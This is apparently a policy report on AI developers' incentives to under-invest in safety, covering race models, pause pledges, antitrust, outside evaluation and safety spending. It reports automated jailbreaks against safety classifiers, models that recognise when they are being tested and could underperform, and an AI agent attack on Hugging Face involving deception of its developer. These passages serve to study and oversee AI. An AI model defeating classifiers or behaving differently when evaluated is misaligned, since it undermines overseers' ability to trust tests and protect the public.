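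A company can't lose more money than it has, so financial losses will rarely be that large compared with the prize. To keep both firms careful, the managers would have to fear for their own lives or their families' lives. That fear could be enough if they expected AI to kill everyone, but in an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people worldwide, as in Righetti's main scenario, an average person's chance of dying would be about 1 in 3,000. The managers also have to believe in the danger. If they think a fast winner would cause a disaster only 2 percent of the time, the loss needed to keep both firms careful rises from 417 to 3,750.

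When *C* is between 417 and 1,667, mutual care and mutual racing are both stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other. With *C* at 500, a firm should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 78 percent likely to be careful too. With *C* at 1,000, that threshold falls to 22 percent. Credible information about a rival's safeguards could end the race in this range, but developers often lack it. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards.

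### More rivals and better information

In their 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman extended the argument to any number of teams. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI would be safe if it won. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Enmity, which also runs from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely. At 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

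When the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. It will do so unless it prefers to let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *Δ*/*e* without being undercut. With full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety equals its lead, so two evenly matched teams take no precautions.

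Adding teams tends to shrink the top team's lead over the second. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity between teams is at its maximum, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from one-third to one-sixth and raises the chance of a disaster from 67 to 83 percent.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the teams do somewhat better. Each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), where *n* is the number of teams and *μ* is the highest possible capability. In the same example, the chance of a disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Teams choose the lowest safety levels when they know that the race is close.

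These percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, since the model assumes a single race with a definite end. But the result complicates the case for openness. Learning that a rival is careful makes it easier for a developer to be careful, but learning that the rival is only weeks behind may make it harder. OpenAI has begun publishing its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in the hope that developers will adopt it as a common yardstick. That would help them enforce a shared limit on capability, but without a limit, they could also use it to see how close the race is. The race does seem close. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

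### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five factors that help companies cooperate on safety. Each of them corresponds to a number in the two-firm game:

| Factor | Meaning | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Companies expect one another to be careful | The probability a firm assigns to a careful rival |
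| Shared upside | All gain a lot if all are careful | The 49.5 that each firm gets from mutual care |
| Low exposure | A careful company loses little if others race | A careful firm's 20 percent chance against a fast one |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by racing while others are careful | A fast firm's 80 percent chance against a careful one |
| Shared downside | All lose a lot if all race | The 10 percent chance of losing *C* |

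The outcome depends heavily on how much of an advantage speed gives. If a fast firm beat a careful one only 60 percent of the time, mutual care would be stable once *C* passed about 185 instead of 417, and racing would stop being stable at about 278. Askell and colleagues concede that being first may not be worth much in AI. A later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that late entrants often do better. They also doubt that the race has an end point, since companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead. This would preserve the pressure for speed but also give companies repeated chances to respond to one another's conduct.

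Anthropic's founders hoped that a company could gain a competitive advantage by being careful. Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If being careful attracts talented staff, it reduces the advantage of speed. However, the main evidence for this is the account of an executive with an interest in the conclusion. He also admits that the method works best for a leading company, and that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade-off in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, because he thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are badly inadequate.

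Experts take the danger from racing seriously but seem to think it can be reduced. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition between developers or states at 16.6 percent over five years if current practices continued. With practical countermeasures, they put it at 10 percent or less, although the chances for dangerous capabilities and weapons were still above 10 percent. The panel's definition of catastrophe was loose, however. It included a financial loss of $100 billion as well as a million deaths, which would be a loss of nearly $9 trillion at FEMA's value per life.

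### The example of drug makers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that drug makers also compete, yet drug safety has not collapsed. They have strong reason to hurry, since a successful new drug can earn billions.

In the United States, the law keeps drug companies from skipping the safety work. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, Congress began requiring evidence of safety before a new drug could go on sale. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad, it also required makers to prove that their drugs worked. A company that skips the trials cannot sell its drug. In the two-firm game, such a law removes the fast option, so both firms get the result of mutual care without having to trust each other.

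AI has no comparable minimum standard. California's SB 53, for example, doesn't make developers pass a safety test before they release a model. Such a test would also be harder to design than a drug trial. A trial with several thousand patients can reveal a drug's common side effects, but no trial can measure how often a model would contribute to a very rare catastrophe. And an AI agent can harm people before its developer sells anything, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Carlsmith's example is therefore good evidence that competition doesn't have to ruin safety, but it does little to show that AI developers will be careful without a regulator.

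### Safety frameworks and the pledge to pause

Developers can try to set a minimum standard themselves by promising certain safeguards in their safety frameworks. If a developer's rivals believe its promise, they have less reason to fear that it will exploit their caution.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models whenever it could not meet the safeguards required for them. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI, but otherwise the commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

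An October 2024 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI included a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI has to confirm that the risk has changed and announce the adjustment, and it has to remain more protective than the other developer.

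Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and treats some of the strongest safeguards as industry-wide recommendations.

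In the game, a company has reason to want such an exit, since it would lose most of its chance of winning by being careful against a fast rival and would barely make the world safer. But if every framework has one, a single careless developer can release all the others from their promises. The exit is also most likely to apply when the race is close, which is when Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts the least safety.

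A promise that depends on what rivals do can still work if everyone can check what the others are doing. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic made such an offer in June 2026, saying it expected to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Without verification, appeals for a joint pause have achieved little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

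Turning frameworks into legal duties doesn't guarantee that they will guide decisions. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its scaling policy. He worries that a company could satisfy the law with one document and make its decisions by another.

### Amodei's plan to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to make its models more capable at a slower rate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons. First, since about that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, and this development could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet and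 cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support.
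- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei does not want to stop training. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks an extra year or two would be much more useful now, because researchers could learn a lot from current models.

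Altman agreed within hours and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not prevent another incident in internal testing like the Hugging Face attack.

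Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

Some critics distrusted the plan because of who proposed it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that burdensome rules would protect established companies from start-ups and open models. Anthropic might well profit from a slowdown that preserved its lead. A leader's financial interest is a reason to have someone else write the rules, but it isn't evidence about whether a slower race would be safer.

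### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

An agreement between competitors to delay new products is close to the kind that American antitrust law treats most severely. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they normally condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering the justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause the same way.

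He illustrates the problem with a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, because the law applies only to agreements. A formal contract among the developers would be the riskiest. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. Binding commitments, notifications and penalties would make a pause more reliable, but they would be evidence of an illegal agreement.

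Courts may not accept safety as a defence either. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, since most of the potential victims are not party to any transaction. A company relying on this defence would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

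Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public agreement with a rival's essay seems weak evidence of a binding deal, but the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even cautious talks.

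AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials have been reluctant. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could allow cooperation on safety and invited developers to bring him specific concerns. His predecessor Jonathan Kanter said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

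The officials are probably right about sharing technical information. A 2014 policy statement already reassures companies that they can exchange details of cyber threats, and developers could plausibly share jailbreaks or containment methods on similar terms. The statement does not settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them, and Amodei's second step requires such an agreement. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution. If the law required developers to stop at certain thresholds, they could do so without conspiring.

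### The proposals of November 2026

By the end of November, developers were asking for such legislation more openly. Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can build its own successors, and rules to pace frontier development. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that regulators could block the training or use of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one.

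Anthropic has adopted its own trial waiting period of 14 days. The law it wants would require it to wait at least four times as long. The difference roughly indicates how much more caution a leading developer will accept when its rivals have to do the same.

OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improved. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. OpenAI concedes that applying the standards will take some judgment, which leaves room for a company to judge its own model leniently.

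Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story, reports that Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was no way forward without regulation. The companies had also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. But by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, no new law had followed.

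David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, while companies that make many small, specialized models can't. Lawmakers could address much of this objection by exempting models trained with little computing power, as California does, although small open-weight models would still pose some risk.

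An American law would not bind Chinese developers either. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single 90-day delay would use up a quarter to a half of that lead if it held back American progress by the full 90 days. It might use up less, because developers could continue other work while they waited. Amodei wants to protect the lead with export controls while the United States seeks an agreement with China on safety.

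## What outsiders can check

Liability, insurance and agreements between rivals work only if someone outside the company can tell a well-guarded model from a poorly guarded one. If nobody can, a developer that spends heavily on safeguards looks the same as one that doesn't, and it gets no reward for the extra spending.

### Used cars and safeguards

The economist George Akerlof analysed this kind of problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. The seller knows whether a car is good, but the buyer doesn't. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and each car is worth 50 percent more to a buyer. Every car should then find a buyer. But at a price of $1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than $1,000 to them will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000.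 If the price drops to $750, the owners of the best remaining cars leave the market and the average value falls again. This continues until nobody trades.

Something similar can happen with safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million a year, and an insurer would charge a developer $20 million a year with it and $60 million without it. The safeguard would then save a developer more in premiums than it costs. But if the insurer can't tell which developers have the safeguard, and half of them do, it will charge everyone about $40 million. A developer that drops the safeguard saves $30 million, and its premium hardly changes. Once all the developers have dropped it, each pays $60 million, although each would have paid only $50 million for the safeguard and insurance together if they had all kept it and could prove it.

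The buyer of a bad car usually finds out within weeks, but a flawed safeguard against a rare event may appear to work until the event happens. Suppose one developer's safeguards leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year and another's leave a 1 in 100 chance. The first developer has about a 99 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the second has about a 90 percent chance. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence of which developer has the better safeguards.

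Akerlof's "The Market for Lemons" also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, but a developer may be wrong about its own safeguards. Anthropic, for example, went 11 months with its biology classifiers turned off for its contractors.

A car dealer can reassure buyers with a warranty, but an AI developer's promise to pay for the damage from an epidemic would be worth little, because the developer couldn't afford it. Outsiders therefore have to rely on inspection. The results have to reach someone with a reason to act on them, such as a regulator or an insurer, since most customers wouldn't choose a model for how well it filters dangerous biology requests.

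### Testing what a model can do

Outsiders testing a model for dangerous capabilities need access to the right versions of it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, asks developers for one version as close as possible to the one they will release and another without filters or safety training. Refusals can hide what a model is capable of, so the second version shows what an attacker would get after defeating the safeguards. In its published principles, SecureBio promises to disclose which versions it received and to say if its access was inadequate.

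The score also depends on the test. A model may do much better with more time or better tools, so two evaluators can get different results from the same model. NTI warns that, without consistent reporting, readers may attribute such differences to the models themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that covers what a test measures, how the evaluators ran it and how the results affected the developer's decisions.

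For the most dangerous tasks, a direct test may be illegal. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers who study AI help with weapons development, or publish the results, could inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. An outside evaluator can check a developer's claims about the substitute task, but both the evaluator and the developer have to guess how well the result applies to weapons development. Evidence about what states do with AI is also often classified.

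### Testing the safeguards

Outsiders can test the safeguards on a public model without the developer's permission. For example, the refusal tracker that Marshall and colleagues run shows how answers to biology questions change over time. Such tests can also find weaknesses that a company's own programme missed. The UK AI Security Institute developed an automated attack that didn't need a human-written jailbreak as a starting point. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports that the attack raised the average rate of harmful responses from 0 to 25.5 percent against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and that the rate reached 75.6 percent against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack cost between $210 and $330 per system. These rates are for the classifiers alone, without account monitoring.

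FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it costs to find a universal jailbreak for each model and subject by random search. When the search finds none, FAR.AI gives a statistical lower bound on the cost instead. For example, suppose an evaluator makes 3,000 attempts at $1 each and all fail. If one attempt in 1,000 worked, all 3,000 would fail only about 5 percent of the time, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that a jailbreak costs at least $1,000 on average. The bound holds only for that method of attack, and a cleverer one could be much cheaper. FAR.AI found that protection varies greatly between companies and between subjects, with some defences hardened and others quick and cheap to break.

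There is still no agreed way to decide whether a safeguard is good enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations:

- Developers should report results on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk, along with how often their safeguards block harmless questions.
- They should report in a standard way how easily someone can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs afterwards.
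- They should report on each major way of offering the model, since the safeguards may differ between customers and platforms.
- They should specify how the safeguards will get stronger as the model becomes more helpful to an attacker, even within one capability tier.
- They should explain how they reassess the safeguards when somebody finds a new weakness.
- As models become more capable in science, they should offer vetted researchers special access.
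- Where they relax restrictions for those researchers, they should add other oversight.

The contractor episode illustrates the third recommendation. An evaluator who tested Claude only once, through the public service, would have found the classifiers working there and missed that they were off elsewhere.

GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine several results into a judgement about which attackers a deployment can withstand. They would resemble RAND's five levels for weight security. Safeguards outside the model will be harder to cover. GovAI notes that current evaluations largely leave out access controls and monitoring after release, which outsiders can't observe by sending the model questions.

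### Reviewing the developer's own argument

Some developers write a risk report explaining why they think the danger from a model is acceptable. An outside reviewer can check whether the evidence supports that conclusion. To do this properly, the reviewer needs the unpublished data and answers to follow-up questions.

Anthropic has allowed several such reviews. In October 2025 METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, for which Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts. In 2026 SecureBio reviewed an unredacted version of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio called this review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*.

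METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found problems in another section of the same report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development in any field, relying partly on an internal survey of how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely.

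METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because there were no public reports that the model had automated a key field. Some of this evidence became available only after Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have informed the decision to release it.

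A reviewer also has to judge the model against a threshold that the developer chose. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may help significantly but do not meet the new threshold. A reviewer could agree with every fact and still think the old threshold was right. Partly for this reason, Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, but they found the biological evidence too limited to set a numerical one.

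Developers can also decide not to have a review. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic promises risk reports every three to six months but promises only to "work towards" public external review of them. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, can demand an outside audit of the reports, but The Next Web found that the trust had not asked for one. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, though it gave outsiders a near-final version to check for some other risks.

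### What the law requires

Most of the duties now in force require developers to disclose what they do, but few require them to let in outside inspectors. The table also includes two sets of promises made in September 2026.

| Measure | Who is covered | What they must show, and to whom | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | To the public: a safety framework and, for new models, summaries of risk assessments. To the state: serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risk from internal use | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
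| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | To the public: a safety framework. To the state: serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of such models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations | To the European Commission's AI Office: model tests, risk assessments and serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
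| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | To an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board: internal controls | None | Signed September 2026 |
| Pledges to host evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | To embedded outside evaluators: access like that of employees | None | Announced September 2026 |

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish and forbids them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They must say how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model are reportable incidents only if somebody is killed or injured. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only under a separate clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

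European law goes further by requiring developers to test their models and reduce the risks they find. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which normally calls for independent outside evaluation as well. The maximum fine is also much larger. At 3 percent of turnover, it would be €1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

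The rules may be harder to enforce than the fines suggest. *Five Things* cites a count of 145 staff at the AI Office, fewer than a quarter of whom work directly on regulation and compliance. The office is buying some of the expertise it lacks. SecureBio (2026) says the office chose a group led by FAR.AI, which includes SecureBio and GovAI, and that SecureBio will develop tests for biological threats. Outside evaluation is still a small field, and the same few organizations write the standards, run the tests and advise the regulators.

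Two California bills proposed rules for inspectors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state license private organizations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had a defence in lawsuits over harm from their models. This would have given developers a financial reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would make auditors register with the state before carrying out AI audits required by state law, and would let people report auditors' misconduct.

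The United States has no comparable federal law. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, no comprehensive federal regime requires third-party audits, review before release or incident reporting. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable to the public, some officials feared that users could get around its safeguards, and they improvised because they had no lasting system for evaluating such models. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators and disclose the results.

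### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

President Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor could still help, especially one who reports to directors rather than to the managers in charge of a release. In a listed company, directors who ignored a written warning might later have to explain themselves to shareholders.

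Embedded evaluators could see more than an auditor who visits once a year. METR's researchers had only six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator with an employee's access could have seen the monitoring alert two weeks before the attack. But OpenAI's staff saw that alert and let the tests continue. How much the pledges help will therefore depend on whether evaluators can take a concern to somebody who can stop a run, and whether they can publish it if the company does nothing.

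Researchers at outside evaluation organizations may also have weak legal protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would protect people who report safety problems, but *Five Things* warns that it may not cover these researchers.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

An evaluator that needs a developer's money or access has a reason not to offend it. SecureBio accepts payment from companies for some assessments, to cover its costs. It says it discloses which assessments were paid for, never accepts payment that depends on the results, and doesn't let developers remove unfavourable findings. These rules expand on a standard that SecureBio helped write for the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. The rules address open pressure, but a developer can still choose a different evaluator next time.

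Evidence from another industry suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

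A regulator could use the same arrangement for AI, assigning evaluators and funding them through a levy on developers. It would work less well where only two or three organizations have the necessary skill, and a reviewer's work is harder to check by repeating it when the job is to judge an argument rather than take a measurement. METR's criticism of Anthropic shows that reviewers who depend on a company's cooperation can be frank, but Anthropic had volunteered for the review, and a company with more to hide would be less likely to do so.

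### Models that recognize a test

A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could pass an inspection and still be dangerous in use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) had models rate how test-like transcripts were, using a mixture from tests and real use. In random pairs of one test and one real transcript, the best model's rating was higher for the test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group. Later models are more capable and may do better.

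The main model's ability to recognize that it is being tested affects some evaluations more than others. It has little effect on a test of whether a classifier blocks a forbidden question. Capability tests are more vulnerable, because a model could give worse answers than it is able to. Tests of whether an agent stays within its instructions are the most vulnerable. *Five Things* cites an article from the safety organization Redwood Research whose author argues that even the best current assessments are not strong evidence against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. The author was also unsure whether researchers could reliably catch a misaligned frontier model in about a year's time. Evaluators can partly get around the problem by studying records of real use, which is another reason to give them access inside the company.

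A developer can also make a test useless by training the model on the questions, even by accident. SecureBio keeps some questions secret and checks whether models do noticeably worse on them than on the others. It also puts unique strings of text in its tests so it can find leaked copies. Developers receive only overall scores, which makes it harder for them to train models for particular tasks.

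### Secrecy and smaller firms

Some of the evidence would help attackers if developers published it. Anthropic says it redacts its public reports where the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. The second reason is easier to abuse, because an embarrassing fact can also be commercially sensitive. Letting an outsider read the full text is a reasonable compromise, particularly if the outsider also judges the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report and what Anthropic removed from it. SecureBio says in its own reports whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions. The public still has to trust the reviewer, so a second reviewer with the same access would be worthwhile for the most important decisions.

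Giving outside evaluators access to an unguarded model also creates a security risk, because a thief could bribe or hack any of them. A developer can reduce that risk by having evaluators work on the developer's own computers, but this lets the developer watch what they do.

Audits cost small firms proportionally more. A hypothetical $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, but 20 percent for a company with $5 million in revenue. California's threshold mostly avoids this problem, but it means a small company could release the weights of a capable model while owing the public much less information about its risks. Shared benchmarks could provide some of that information at little cost. Outsiders can put Marshall and colleagues' 542 questions to a model without access to the company, and if they have the weights, they can also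 measure how much fine-tuning it takes to remove the model's refusals.

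## What developers do in practice

If developers under-invest in safeguards, some cheap and effective measures should go unused, companies facing the same risk should differ widely in how well they guard against it, and developers should relax their safeguards when rivals do. Costly voluntary restraint would count against the claim. The record of 2026 contains evidence for and against the claim, so how to interpret it depends largely on why developers behave as they do.

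According to the economic arguments, a developer turns down a worthwhile safeguard because other people would get most of the benefit. A developer might also do too little because it doesn't know what works or believes the risk is small. Liability or regulation can correct poor incentives, but it helps much less when a company is willing to pay for a safeguard that doesn't exist yet.

### What developers disclose about spending

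Developers publish hardly any figures on safety spending that outsiders can compare. The percentages Anthropic and OpenAI have given for classifiers and monitoring refer to different parts of their computing. Staff numbers would be hard to compare too, because the same engineer's work may make a model both safer and more useful.

Anthropic's finances give a rough sense of how much its biology classifiers cost. The company filed to go public in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. If all of this computing had served customers, and the classifiers had used 5 percent of it, the figure Amodei gave for some models, they would have cost about $450 million, or less than 3 percent of revenue. The true cost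 is probably well below that, since the $8.95 billion also covers training.

Anthropic could afford to spend more on safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash at $131 billion. But computing power is harder to get than cash, and a chip running safety experiments can't train the next product at the same time.

### OpenAI's 20 percent promise

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much more capable than people, over four years. It set up a team for this, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team,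 that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

The promise would have been smaller than it sounds even if OpenAI had kept it, because it covered 20 percent of the computing power the company had in mid-2023. If capacity grew tenfold in four years, that amount would be 2 percent of the later total. The promise's four-year period ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that other alignment research counts towards it, but the company does not appear to have published an account that would let anyone check. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 also uses roughly 20 percent, but of the computing it monitors, so the two figures are unrelated.

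Misaligned incentives explain this case best. Product teams wanted the chips that OpenAI had promised to the team, and breaking the promise carried no penalty. Ignorance is a poor explanation, because OpenAI had announced that the problem was urgent and unsolved and had said how much computing it would devote to it. Its leaders may instead have come to doubt the team's research, which would be a reasonable disagreement.

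### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Their evidence, which ran up to 3 June 2026, consisted of public documents, test results and the companies' answers to a survey. Each reviewer graded against an absolute standard and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

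The table shows results overall and for three of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Previous grade, December 2025 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
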